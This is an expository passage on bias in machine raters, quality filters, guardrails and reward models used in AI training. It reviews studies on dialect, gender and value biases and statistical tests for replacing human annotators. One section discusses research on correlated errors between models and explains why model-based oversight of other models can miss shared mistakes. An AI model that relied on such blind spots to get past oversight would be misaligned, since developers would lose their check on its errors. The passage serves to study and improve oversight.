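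### Style, subject and place

Llama's scores depend on how a page is written as well as on what it teaches. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, another language model rewrote 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Average scores from two similar Nvidia filters rose more, from about 1.2 to 1.6. Depending on the filter, 5–7% of the pages scored 2 or less before the rewrite and passed the usual cutoff of 3 after it.

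Some of this follows from the prompt, which withholds points from disorganized pages and rewards a clear, consistent style. A well-organized page may also be better for teaching. But a filter that rewards presentation will tend to drop useful explanations from forums and personal sites, where people write the way they talk.

In the same study, three master's students scored 100 pages using the instructions given to Llama 3.1 70B. Their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's, so the machine scores look too high even before distillation. However, the team picked pages whose filter scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary pages.

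Earlier quality filters had no scoring instructions. The filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random web pages, and it kept pages that resembled the first group. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools.

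Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores. With other factors held constant, an entirely rural county scored about 7 percentage points below an entirely urban one, and a doubling of local home values added 1 point. These effects were modest, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject mattered much more, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than those about food.

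Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter's scores with human standards of quality. The filter scored articles from unreliable news outlets as highly as those from reliable ones. On 12,100 English-proficiency essays, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's grade did. Nobody had labeled these texts for the filter, so the pattern in its scores came from the choice of reference texts. The researchers didn't train a language model on the filtered text, and school newspapers are a narrow test.

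### African American Language in filtered web text

Web filters also affect how much of a dialect remains in the training data. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 public pretraining collections for African American Language, a broader name for what earlier studies call African American English. It used the same kind of vocabulary-based dialect detector as Sap and colleagues. The detector put the dialect's share of documents at 0.18% in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2, 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. Educational filtering of FineWeb thus seems to have cut the share about thirtyfold.

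The detector is unreliable on web pages, though. Three native speakers of the dialect checked 1,054 texts from C4, an older web collection. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the detector gave a probability of 50–60%, but in only 23.0% of those above 90%, where it should have been most reliable. Many of the false detections were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a good filter should remove.

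The remaining texts were often a poor sample of how people speak. The annotators thought a native speaker was unlikely to have written 51% of the C4 texts that had real features of the dialect. Some were marketing posts by companies. At least 12% of the documents the detector picked out shared long runs of words with hip-hop lyrics. The annotators also rated 28.9% of the texts as inappropriate for a language model to produce and 24.5% as reinforcing stereotypes, but their agreement on these two questions was close to chance, so the percentages are weak evidence of what speakers of the dialect in general would think.

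C4 exists in two versions, one filtered with a block list that deletes every page containing certain words and one without it, so the two can be compared directly. The list removed about 8% of all pages but 37% of those classified as African American Language. It also removed many of the texts that the annotators found inappropriate or stereotyped, so some of that difference was intended.

Deas and colleagues ran 16 model-based filters on 235,490 RedPajama-v2 texts from each dialect to see which had a similar effect. Thirteen, including filters for language and toxicity, gave mainstream English higher average scores. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions had used Wikipedia as their model of good text, so Wikipedia-based filters don't always score the other dialect lower.

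These results are weaker than the count of 13 suggests. The team selected texts to which the detector gave a probability of at least 80%, but in C4 the annotators found real dialect features in only about 30% of such texts. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the test texts labeled "African American Language" were not in that dialect, and the filters may have been giving low scores to lists of keywords. The comparison also used average scores, not the share of texts each filter would delete at its usual cutoff.

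A second test used texts of known origin, all in African American Language. Eleven of the 16 filters scored transcripts of conversations higher than both lyrics and tweets, but few such transcripts are online. The test included no matching texts in mainstream English, so it can't show a dialect penalty. A better test would run each filter on the same content written naturally in both dialects, then train a student model on what passed.

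### An audit by gender and region

Filter audits can also group texts by whom they mention. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran seven systems on the sentences of 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl. Four were pretraining filters: two word lists, Hatebase (slurs) and Shutterstock (sexual words), and two trained models, HateBERT and the Dolma classifier. As the first section described, the Dolma classifier was trained on the Jigsaw comments from Wikipedia. The other three systems were guardrails with about eight billion parameters each: Llama-Guard-3 from Meta, MD-Judge from an academic benchmark, and Qwen3Guard from Alibaba.

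The table shows what percentage of the sentences mentioning each group each system flagged. It leaves out HateBERT, which flagged less than 1% of the sentences for every group.

| Group mentioned | Hatebase | Shutterstock | Dolma | Llama-Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 6.0 | 47.3 | 23.5 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 6.0 | 61.4 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
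| Cisgender people | 5.7 | 48.5 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 3.5 | 76.8 | 20.5 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Western Europe | 15.1 | 46.4 | 29.0 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |
| Central America | 0.2 | 99.3 | 8.1 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |

The sexual word list and all three guardrails flagged mentions of women and transgender people more often. The Dolma classifier hardly distinguished between men and women or between cisgender and transgender people, so training on human-labeled data had not produced the large gender gap found in the word list.

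These rates are hard to interpret because Stranisci and colleagues calculated them only on sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. Suppose a word list flags 10 of every 1,000 sentences about men and 10 of every 1,000 about women. If the other filters flag 10 more sentences about men but only 5 more about women, the word list accounts for 50% of the flagged sentences about men and 67% of those about women. A table of such rates would show a 17-point gap even though the word list flags sentences about both groups at the same rate.

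The way the sentences were selected affects how many the guardrails flag, even though the guardrails played no part in the selection. If sentences about women entered the set mainly because they contained sexual words, guardrails that react to sexual content will flag more of them. Of the 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guardrail called only 1.5–4.2% unsafe. The Central American figures probably have a similar explanation. A list of sexual words matched 99.3% of the sentences about the region, so many of them may come from pornographic or escort sites. Deleting them could still leave a language model with little text about the region, but their deletion wouldn't show that the guardrails react to the region's name.

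Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and said for each whether they would remove the document. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. The Dolma classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors scrape a wart to examine it, which an annotator wanted to keep as health information. This is the sort of mistake to expect when a classifier trained on arguments between Wikipedia editors judges medical text, though one example can't establish the cause.

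The team deliberately included extra sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the 88.5% and 91.3% don't estimate how often these systems are wrong across the web. The annotators also weighed the downsides of deleting a document, whereas a guardrail classifies whether a message to a chatbot is unsafe. The annotators agreed with each other on 85% of the sentences, which corresponds to 0.46 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The study reports the human verdicts only for the sample as a whole, so they can't show whether the differences between groups are bias.

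*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tests five open moderation systems, from a keyword list to two recent guard models, on harmful and harmless sentences that share the same words. For example, "queer" appears both in an insult and in a sentence about fighting for queer rights. The study covers 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was less reliable at ranking harmful sentences above harmless ones than an individual native speaker was at telling them apart. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

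Two of the study's three authors work for a safety company, and the test sentences are harder than ordinary text. Still, the study reveals a problem for any audit that counts only false alarms. A system that works poorly in a language may flag almost nothing written in it, so its speakers appear to be treated fairly while abuse directed at them goes undetected. A student model trained on those labels would learn to classify nearly everything in that language as harmless.

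### Reward models and dialect

Reward models influence chatbots more directly than filters do. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 public reward models on 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard benchmark that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. The team used grammar and spelling rules to convert the prompts and answers from mostly mainstream English into African American Language, then checked whether the reward models still scored the better answer higher.

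All 17 reward models became less accurate, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one case, the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The reward model scored a refusal higher than an answer giving the PIN for the first version, but scored the answer higher for the second.

The reference judgments came from the original benchmark. People made some of them, and others were based on the assumption that a stronger language model wrote the better answer. Mire and colleagues assumed that the same answer would remain better after translation and did not have speakers of the dialect judge the pairs again. In earlier tests of the spelling rules, speakers found that the resulting text kept its meaning well but sounded only moderately natural (3.01 out of 5). Part of the lost accuracy may therefore come from unnatural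 text rather than from the dialect.

The next test compared scores for the same answer in both dialects. On the translated benchmark, every reward model scored mainstream English higher, with standardized differences between 0.44 and 1.03. On 2,365 pairs written by people, six reward models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no clear difference. Those texts were mostly tweets without prompts, which reward models rarely see. The translated version also differed: it was the African American Language version in the benchmark and usually the mainstream English version in the pairs written by people. A penalty for translated text would therefore lower African American Language scores in the benchmark and mostly lower mainstream English scores in the other pairs, so the size of the dialect penalty is still uncertain.

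When a prompt was in African American Language, all 17 reward models scored a reply in mainstream English above a reply in that dialect. A chatbot trained on such scores would probably learn to answer in mainstream English. Many users may prefer that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The loss of accuracy is harder to defend, because it means the reward model is worse at identifying good answers.

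The study trained no chatbots, so it doesn't show how much of either effect would reach users. It also can't show whether the crowdworkers whose preferences were used to train the reward models disliked African American Language. The preference data contained little of the dialect, so most of these workers may never have judged an answer written in it. In that case, the reward models' treatment of the dialect must have come from something other than the workers' judgments of it.

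### Values that come from the base model

Developers build a reward model by taking a language model pretrained on a large part of the web and training it further on preference pairs. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show that the base model affects the reward model's later judgments. They examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma.

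The researchers had reward models score many possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then checked how the models ranked words from a list that psychologists had compiled. The list included agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", which concern a person's own goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", which concern relationships. Across 27 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed in 27 questions about the worst thing.

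These reward models had different developers and training data, so the comparison alone doesn't show that the base model was responsible. Christian and colleagues therefore examined the base models and found the same split in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma assigned to the same words, even before either was trained to follow instructions.

They also turned the difference between the two models into a score. Let $p$ be the probability that Gemma answers with a certain word and $q$ the probability that Llama does. In standard reward training, a higher reward raises a word's log-probability, so $\log q - \log p$ acts like the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. On its own, this ratio can be huge for nonsense words that neither model would ever use, so the team weighted it by the average probability:

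$$\tfrac12(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

If Gemma answers "love" 40% of the time and Llama 5%, the score is −0.47. A nonsense word with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a million scores less than 0.00001, even though the ratio between its probabilities is far larger. Christian and colleagues compared 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored higher than "love" in every pair, and the gap generally grew with model size.

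The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which the team trained new reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical preference pairs and settings. On about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed over the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Both reward models learned from the same labels, so the annotators can't explain the remaining difference.

In runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, the gap between Llama and Gemma shrank as the number of pairs grew, and about 100,000 pairs removed most of it. At the prices Lambert gives, that many human judgments would cost at least $100,000. But a third reward model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, favored communion even more than Gemma's did, and its gap with the other two remained after 106,000 pairs. Some existing reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs also differed clearly by base model, though their training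 method is designed to preserve more of the original language model.

There is no human reference for how highly a reward model should rank freedom against love, so these are differences in values and not measured errors. The team retrained small models by adding a limited set of new weights, which may preserve more of the base model's behavior than full retraining would. They also didn't train chatbots on the scores, and a preference for certain one-word answers might have little effect on a long reply about tax law.

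Even so, the retraining shows that some of a reward model's bias can come from its pretraining rather than its annotators. Preference pairs teach a reward model only about the differences they contain. If few pairs compare freedom with love, or contain African American Language, the labels do little to override what the base model learned. The base model's influence may therefore be greatest on the texts that the annotators never saw. Christian and colleagues didn't test dialect, and Mire and colleagues didn't retrain different base models on the same data, so it is unknown how much of the dialect penalty comes from pretraining.

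Better annotation alone may therefore not be enough. A developer who replaces a skewed group of annotators with a representative one removes the bias in the labels but keeps the bias in the base model. Collecting judgments on texts from the new domain would help more, because those labels can correct the base model directly. No people annotated the pages for FineWeb-Edu, so a developer would have to change the prompt or the scoring model, or check the scores against people's.

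A useful first check is to train two reward models with different base models on the same labels. If they disagree about texts from a new domain, something other than the annotators must be causing the difference. Agreement is less informative, because base models learn from much of the same web text and can share a bias.

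## Tests of whether a machine rater can stand in for human annotators

Before relabeling a dataset, a developer has to decide whether the machine rater is good enough to replace people on that task. Developers usually check this by having people label a sample and reporting how often the rater agrees with them. This check can miss the most harmful kind of bias.

### What an agreement score can hide

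Suppose people label 1,000 comments and call 200 of them offensive. Two raters label the same comments. Each misses 20 of the offensive comments and wrongly flags 20 of the 800 harmless ones, so each agrees with people 96% of the time. Kappa, a common score that corrects for chance, is also the same for both. A rater that flagged 200 comments at random would agree with people $0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 68\%$ of the time, so

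$$\kappa = \frac{0.96 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.875$$

That is excellent by most standards, but 40 of the harmless comments are in a minority dialect. The first rater's 20 false alarms are spread evenly, so about one falls on this group. The second rater's 20 false alarms are all in this group, so it flags half of the harmless comments in the dialect and none of the other 760. Both raters get the same accuracy, kappa and F1, because these measures depend only on the total numbers of misses, false alarms and correct labels.

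Agreement scores also have no fixed pass mark. Even good human annotators don't always match the majority, so a score of 0.6 might be poor on one task and as good as a person's on another. A fairer test compares the machine rater with the person it would replace.

### The alternative annotator test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turn that comparison into a statistical test. The test requires at least three people to label the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

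For example, three annotators, Ana, Ben and Cleo, might each mark the same 100 comments as offensive or harmless. The test starts by leaving Ana out. For each comment, it compares the share of the other two who gave the same label as the model with the share who gave the same label as Ana. Either the model or Ana is closer to the others on that comment, depending on which has the higher share, and equal shares are a tie.

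With yes-or-no labels and two people left to compare against, Ana and the model tie on most comments. The model is closer only when its label matches both Ben's and Cleo's and Ana's matches neither. Ana is closer only when all three people agree and the model's label differs. Suppose the model's label differs from all three people's on 6 comments. On 12 other comments, Ana disagrees with both Ben and Cleo, and the model's label matches theirs on 9 of those. Repeating the comparison for Ben and Cleo gives this table.

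| Person left out | Model closer to the others | Person closer to the others | Model at least as close | Person at least as close | p-value | Model beats this person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 6 | 94% | 91% | 0.0006 | Yes |
| Ben | 6 | 6 | 94% | 94% | 0.0025 | Yes |
| Cleo | 1 | 6 | 94% | 99% | 0.029 | No |

The p-values come from a test with a built-in allowance, $\varepsilon$, for the model's lower cost. Let $\bar d$ be the person's percentage minus the model's, written as a fraction, so it is −0.03 for Ana and 0.05 for Cleo. The model beats a person if $\bar d$ is reliably below $\varepsilon$, which a developer checks with

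$$t = \frac{\bar d - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of comments and $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences on single comments. The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which Calderon and colleagues recommend when the model would replace crowdworkers. They suggest 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, who cost more.

Running several tests makes a false result more likely, so the method applies stricter limits than the usual 0.05. For three annotators, it compares the p-values, from smallest to largest, with 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. Cleo's p-value of 0.029 is just above the last limit, so the model beats only two of the three people. Its winning rate is 0.67, which passes because it is at least 0.5.

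Whether a model passes depends heavily on the allowance, $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the model in this example would not beat any annotator, even Ana. In an analysis of four models, Calderon and colleagues found that nearly all passed on nearly every dataset when $\varepsilon$ was above 0.3, while below 0.05 they all failed on every dataset but one. A report that a model "passed" means little without the value of $\varepsilon$ and a reason for choosing it.

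In the main experiments, which covered six models from 2024 and earlier and ten datasets, at least one model passed on nine of the datasets. No model passed on the tenth, MT-Bench, where experts compared two chatbot conversations. Of the ten datasets, MT-Bench is the closest to the preference labels used in chatbot training.

The test has a more basic problem with value labels, which is that the model beats Ana most easily because she dissents most often. If Ana is the only one of the three who speaks the minority dialect, the test rewards the model for disagreeing with the person most likely to understand the comments. Calderon and colleagues prove that, with this scoring, a rater that always gives the majority vote scores at least as well as every annotator on every item. For subjective tasks, they suggest giving more weight to annotators from minority groups or to items that a single person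 flagged, which requires the developer to decide whose views deserve the extra weight.

When some labels are rare, a machine rater can also pass the test by always giving the most common one. In one task, experts gave summaries the top score for consistency 89% of the time, and a model that always gave the top score would have passed. On a random sample of Wikipedia comments, where attacks are rare, a rater that never flagged anything would pass easily. The proposed remedy is to give more weight to items whose majority label is rare.

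### A test for annotators who each label only a few items

Crowdworkers join and leave projects, so the same people often don't label every item, and many datasets don't record who gave which label. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of their 20 datasets didn't meet the requirements of earlier tests. Their variant of those tests, from November 2026, needs at least three labels per item but not the annotators' identities.

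It measures what happens to a panel's agreement when a model takes one seat. A computer draws a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each. It then makes a copy in which the model's label replaces one of the three, and calculates an agreement score for both versions, $R_h$ for the all-human panel and $R_m$ for the mixed one. After hundreds of repetitions, the model passes if

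$$R_m - R_h + 0.1\,(1 - R_h)$$

is above zero in at least 95% of them. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. The model doesn't have to improve the panel, only to avoid making it worse by more than a set margin. If people's agreement is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel's agreement has to be reliably above 0.56.

The margin grows as people agree less. In simulations, a rater that labeled at random began to pass the test once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using it only when agreement is at least 0.2.

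They ran 18 models on the 20 datasets. With each model's best prompt, 95 of 201 combinations passed. The test often needed only about 100 items. The task mattered more than the model. In the main results, every model passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews and none passed on the severity of hate speech. One image dataset had known correct answers, so the team could check the test's verdicts. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

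Like its predecessor, the ordinary version of the test favors models that agree with the majority of annotators. In a simulation with a larger and a smaller group of annotators, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when that group was heavily outnumbered, even if the model made fewer random errors than people.

A group-wise version runs the test separately within each group of annotators. Omar and colleagues applied it to DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. Four models passed against the whole pool, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among the 22 Latinx annotators, and one of them failed in two more groups. The failures were narrow, and a good rater is more likely to fail at least once in 13 tests than in one. The three models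 were also compared with the same 22 people, so their failures aren't independent evidence. The result is a good reason to collect more labels from Latinx annotators, but it is only weak evidence of bias against them.

Omar and colleagues state that their test "cannot detect errors that the LLM shares with the human annotators". Human agreement is the test's only standard, so if all the annotators flag harmless text in a dialect and the model has learned to do the same, the mixed panel agrees perfectly and the model passes. The alternative annotator test has the same limit.

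### Results for each group and domain

The texts need to be divided into groups as well as the annotators, because the second rater in the opening example was biased against a group of texts. A random sample of 100 of those 1,000 comments would contain about four harmless ones in the minority dialect. The rater would wrongly flag about two of them, too few for anyone to notice.

A developer has to collect such texts on purpose. A sample of 100 harmless comments in the dialect is enough to estimate a false-alarm rate of 50% to within about 10 points. Reporting misses and false alarms separately also helps, because the lasting harm comes from errors that favor one label. The people who judge these comments should include speakers of the dialect, as in the anger-detection study that took its reference labels from African American annotators.

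Calderon and colleagues recommend testing a model separately in each domain, correcting for the total number of comparisons, and reporting in how many domains it passed. A single overall verdict can hide differences like those they found on photographs of skin lesions, where every model tested passed on questions about color but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. Testing five domains, with 100 items per domain and three annotators per item, would take 1,500 human judgments, or at least $1,500 at the price Lambert gives for human preference data. That is affordable for five domains but not for hundreds, and Calderon and colleagues leave open how to choose a representative few.

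### When the labels match but the reasons differ

Two rules can give the same labels in one domain and different labels in another. Asking for reasons is one way to find such cases before the machine rater is used in a new domain. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected labels and reasons from people and models for 500 short moral scenarios, with three annotators per scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority label 88–89% of the time.

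In 100 of the scenarios, someone gives an excuse for not doing a duty. In one, a person asked whether they should pay cash at a toll booth answers that they stole the car. All three human annotators and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the annotators chose "irrelevant" as the reason, because stealing a car has no bearing on the toll, while every model chose "morally wrong". Across these 100 scenarios, the annotators' most common reason was "irrelevant", at 37.9%, while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time.

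These reasons would lead to different labels in some cases. For example, someone who promised to drive their sister to school might say that their license was suspended for speeding. A person who checks relevance would probably accept the excuse, because driving would be illegal, but a rater that reacts to the wrongdoing might reject it. A student model trained on such labels would learn the rater's rule, even though both rules gave the same label in the stolen car case.

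Machidon and colleagues didn't test new cases like this, and their five annotators had similar Central European backgrounds. People also differ a lot from one another in their reasons. When annotators chose which moral principles applied to these excuses, two people's choices overlapped by 0.265 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a person's and a model's by slightly less, 0.235. The gap was larger for the choice between reasons such as "irrelevant" and "morally wrong", where two people agreed 63% of the time and a person and a model 54%. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its label, so stated reasons are best used to suggest test items on which the two rules would disagree.

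### Ambiguous items or a faulty rater?

When a model's labels disagree with the reference labels, the model may be wrong or the item may be ambiguous. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish these cases by giving a few of the items to new annotators, with the same instructions as the model. If the new annotators also disagree with the reference labels, the task is probably difficult.

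The method is for labels on an ordered scale, such as grammar scores from 1 to 4. It treats an answer that is one level off as a blurred boundary and an answer that is two or more levels off as a misunderstanding of the concept. For each kind of error, let $h$ be the share of items that people get wrong and $m$ the share that the model gets wrong. The part of the model's error that comes from the task is then

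$$\frac{h}{h+m}\, m$$

and the rest belongs to the model. If people are wrong on 10% of items and the model on 30%, the formula attributes 7.5 points to the task and 22.5 to the model.

The team tested this on four education tasks, such as classifying a tutor's moves in a conversation. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-5 reduced the model's part of the error, while the task's part changed by less than one point. The formula produces much of that stability by itself, so the result is weaker support for the method than the team takes it to be. In the example, if the model's error fell from 30% to 20%, the task's part would fall only from 7.5 to 6.7 points, whatever the real causes were.

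The formula also uses only totals, so it can't show whether people and the model were wrong about the same items. A developer who has several human labels per item can check this directly. Ambiguity may explain errors on items that divide people, but it is an unlikely explanation for errors on items where everyone agrees. A bias that the new annotators share with the model would still make the task look difficult. The published estimates are also rough, because they rest on two annotators and at most 40 items per task. The method is most useful for identifying tasks where people can't agree on the answers either, so that developers know not to keep tuning the rater.

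### Where the reference labels come from

Every test so far relies on human labels, which are a useful standard only if people made them independently of the model. Many developers instead show annotators the model's label and ask them to correct it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how this affects the labels.

Crowdworkers read 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, and chose which of 20 themes applied. Five people labeled each quote. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, either as text or already highlighted. The overlap between the workers' majority labels and GPT-4's was 40% without suggestions and 81–87% with them, depending on how the suggestions appeared.

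The same GPT-4 model seemed much better when it was judged against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as text. Its average F1 score was 0.79 against those labels and 0.47 against the independent labels. The suggestions could also change a study's conclusions. Workers who saw them found 19 quotes about people basing vaccine decisions on data, compared with 4 for workers who didn't.

Some of the new labels may have been right, since a suggestion can help a tired reader notice a theme they would otherwise miss. The workers did no worse on simple comprehension questions. But they weren't faster, and nobody can use their labels to check the model that suggested them. In the example with Ana, Ben and Cleo, the model loses only when all three people contradict it. If just one of them had accepted its suggestion on each of those six comments, it would have had no losses.

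Annotators may also consult a model without telling anyone. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that companies had dismissed several contractors working on OpenAI's models for this. One contractor admitted to it, and another described seeing colleagues do it "all the time". Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said its contracts forbid using language models for the work and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. An internal document told reviewers to judge the overall pattern of a person's work and not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable.

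A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Four interviews can't show how common any of this is. Random choices mostly make the reference labels noisier, but answers copied from a chatbot push the labels toward typical model output, so a machine rater tested against those labels would look better than it is. Supervised sessions where annotators can't open a chatbot are worth paying for when the audit sample is small.

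Honest annotators may also judge differently when tired or upset. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that this could bias preference data. Suppose 70% of rested annotators prefer a measured answer to a very emotional one, but only 50% do after hours of distressing material. If half of the judgments come from each condition, 60% will favor the measured answer. Collecting more judgments under the same conditions won't change that, as with any bias that annotators share.

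Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data showing that such shifts occur. They propose auditing publicly available models for a particular emotional style in their answers, but such a style could have many other causes. A company that collects labels could run a more direct test by showing the same items to the same people early and late in a work shift. It would need to record workload, breaks and what each person had just read, which preference datasets usually leave out.

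### Why a second model is a weak check

Human labels are expensive and imperfect, but a second model can replace them as a check on a first model's labels only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Suppose each is wrong on 10% of items. If their errors are independent, the second model will be right on about 90% of the items the first gets wrong and can expose those mistakes. If both are wrong on the same 8% of items, the second can expose only 20% of the first's mistakes.

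Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this overlap with a score that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two accurate models agree often even if they have nothing in common. In its simplest form, the score compares $c_{\text{obs}}$, the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, with $c_{\text{exp}}$, the share expected from independent models:

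$$\frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

For the two models above, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. If their errors are independent, the score is 0. If both models get the same 8% of items wrong, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.96 and the score is 0.78. The full version of the score also uses the models' probabilities and checks whether they chose the same wrong answer. Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of popular models become more similar as the models become more capable, so although better models make fewer mistakes, another good model may be less likely to catch the remaining ones.

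In one study, nine models judged whether 39 models had answered difficult exam questions correctly, without seeing the answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since accurate models resemble each other, but the link remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

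This matters for relabeling because training on a rater's labels is likely to make a student more like the rater. If the same model, or a close relative, then grades the student, it may reward the resemblance. Researchers call this preference leakage. But in Yeh and Li's benchmark, GPT-4o did not favor the chatbots trained on data it had cleaned. Goel and colleagues studied judges from 2024 on questions with right answers, so the size of the effect on value labels is unknown.

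Using a judge from another company reduces the problem but may not remove it. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, Llama's labels matched GPT-4's with an average F1 score of 0.62, although neither model scored above 0.47 against people who had seen no suggestions. If Llama had been the only check on GPT-4, it would have confirmed many labels that the crowdworkers did not choose. Developers can still use disagreement between models to choose items for people to review, but they also need independent human labels on some items where the models agree to learn how reliable that agreement is.

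## Estimating and correcting rater bias with a small human-labeled sample

A rater that fails the tests in the previous section may still be useful. If people label a small sample of the same texts, a developer can measure how far the machine labels differ from human ones on average and subtract the difference. This works even for a badly biased rater. But it only corrects an average, such as the share of comments on a site that are offensive, and not the individual labels a student model learns from.

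### Subtracting the average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced the basic method. The rater labels a large set of texts, and people label a small random sample from the same source. The rater labels that sample too, so the developer can compare the two kinds of label on the same texts:

$$\text{corrected average} = \text{machine average} - \text{average of (machine label} - \text{human label)}$$

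Suppose 10% of the texts in a target domain are offensive. The rater misses 10% of those and wrongly flags 23% of the harmless ones, which is the false-alarm rate of the two-dialect rater on its new site. It then flags $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.23 = 29.7\%$ of all texts. With "offensive" counted as 1 and "harmless" as 0, the machine average in the human-labeled sample is about 19.7 points too high, and subtracting that excess gives a corrected estimate that centers on 10%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method gives valid confidence intervals whatever model made the predictions, so the rater doesn't have to be accurate.

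A poor rater makes the estimate less precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the standard error, the typical size of the random error, when labels are yes or no. With machine labels for 10,000 target texts and both machine and human labels for another 400, the standard error is about 0.022. The 400 human labels alone would give 0.015, so this developer would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the rater. People call only 10% of texts offensive, but the rater disagrees with them on 21.7%, which makes the average disagreement harder to estimate than the average human label.

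*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem with a weight, $\lambda$, that sets how much the machine labels count:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar Y_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(\bar M_{\text{large}} - \bar M_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar Y_{\text{sample}}$ is the average human label in the small sample, and the two $\bar M$ terms are the average machine labels in the large set and the small sample. A weight of 0 ignores the rater, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight in this example is about 0.28, which lowers the standard error to about 0.0135. The 400 human labels then give about the same precision as 490 would without a rater. Unlimited machine labels would raise that figure only to about 496, because the correlation between the rater's labels and human labels limits the gain.

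Chen and colleagues prove that no method is more precise than the best-weighted version for yes-or-no labels in large samples. They also compare the original method with an older one from medical statistics, which estimates the rater's flip rates and solves for the true share, much as a noise-matrix correction does. The older method is always less precise in large samples, and its standard error in this example is about 0.031.

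A developer can use the same calculation to decide how many human labels to collect. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives formulas for this and warns against planning a study as if machine labels were human ones. In the example, a standard error of 0.01 requires 900 human labels alone, or about 740 combined with the rater's 10,000 labels.

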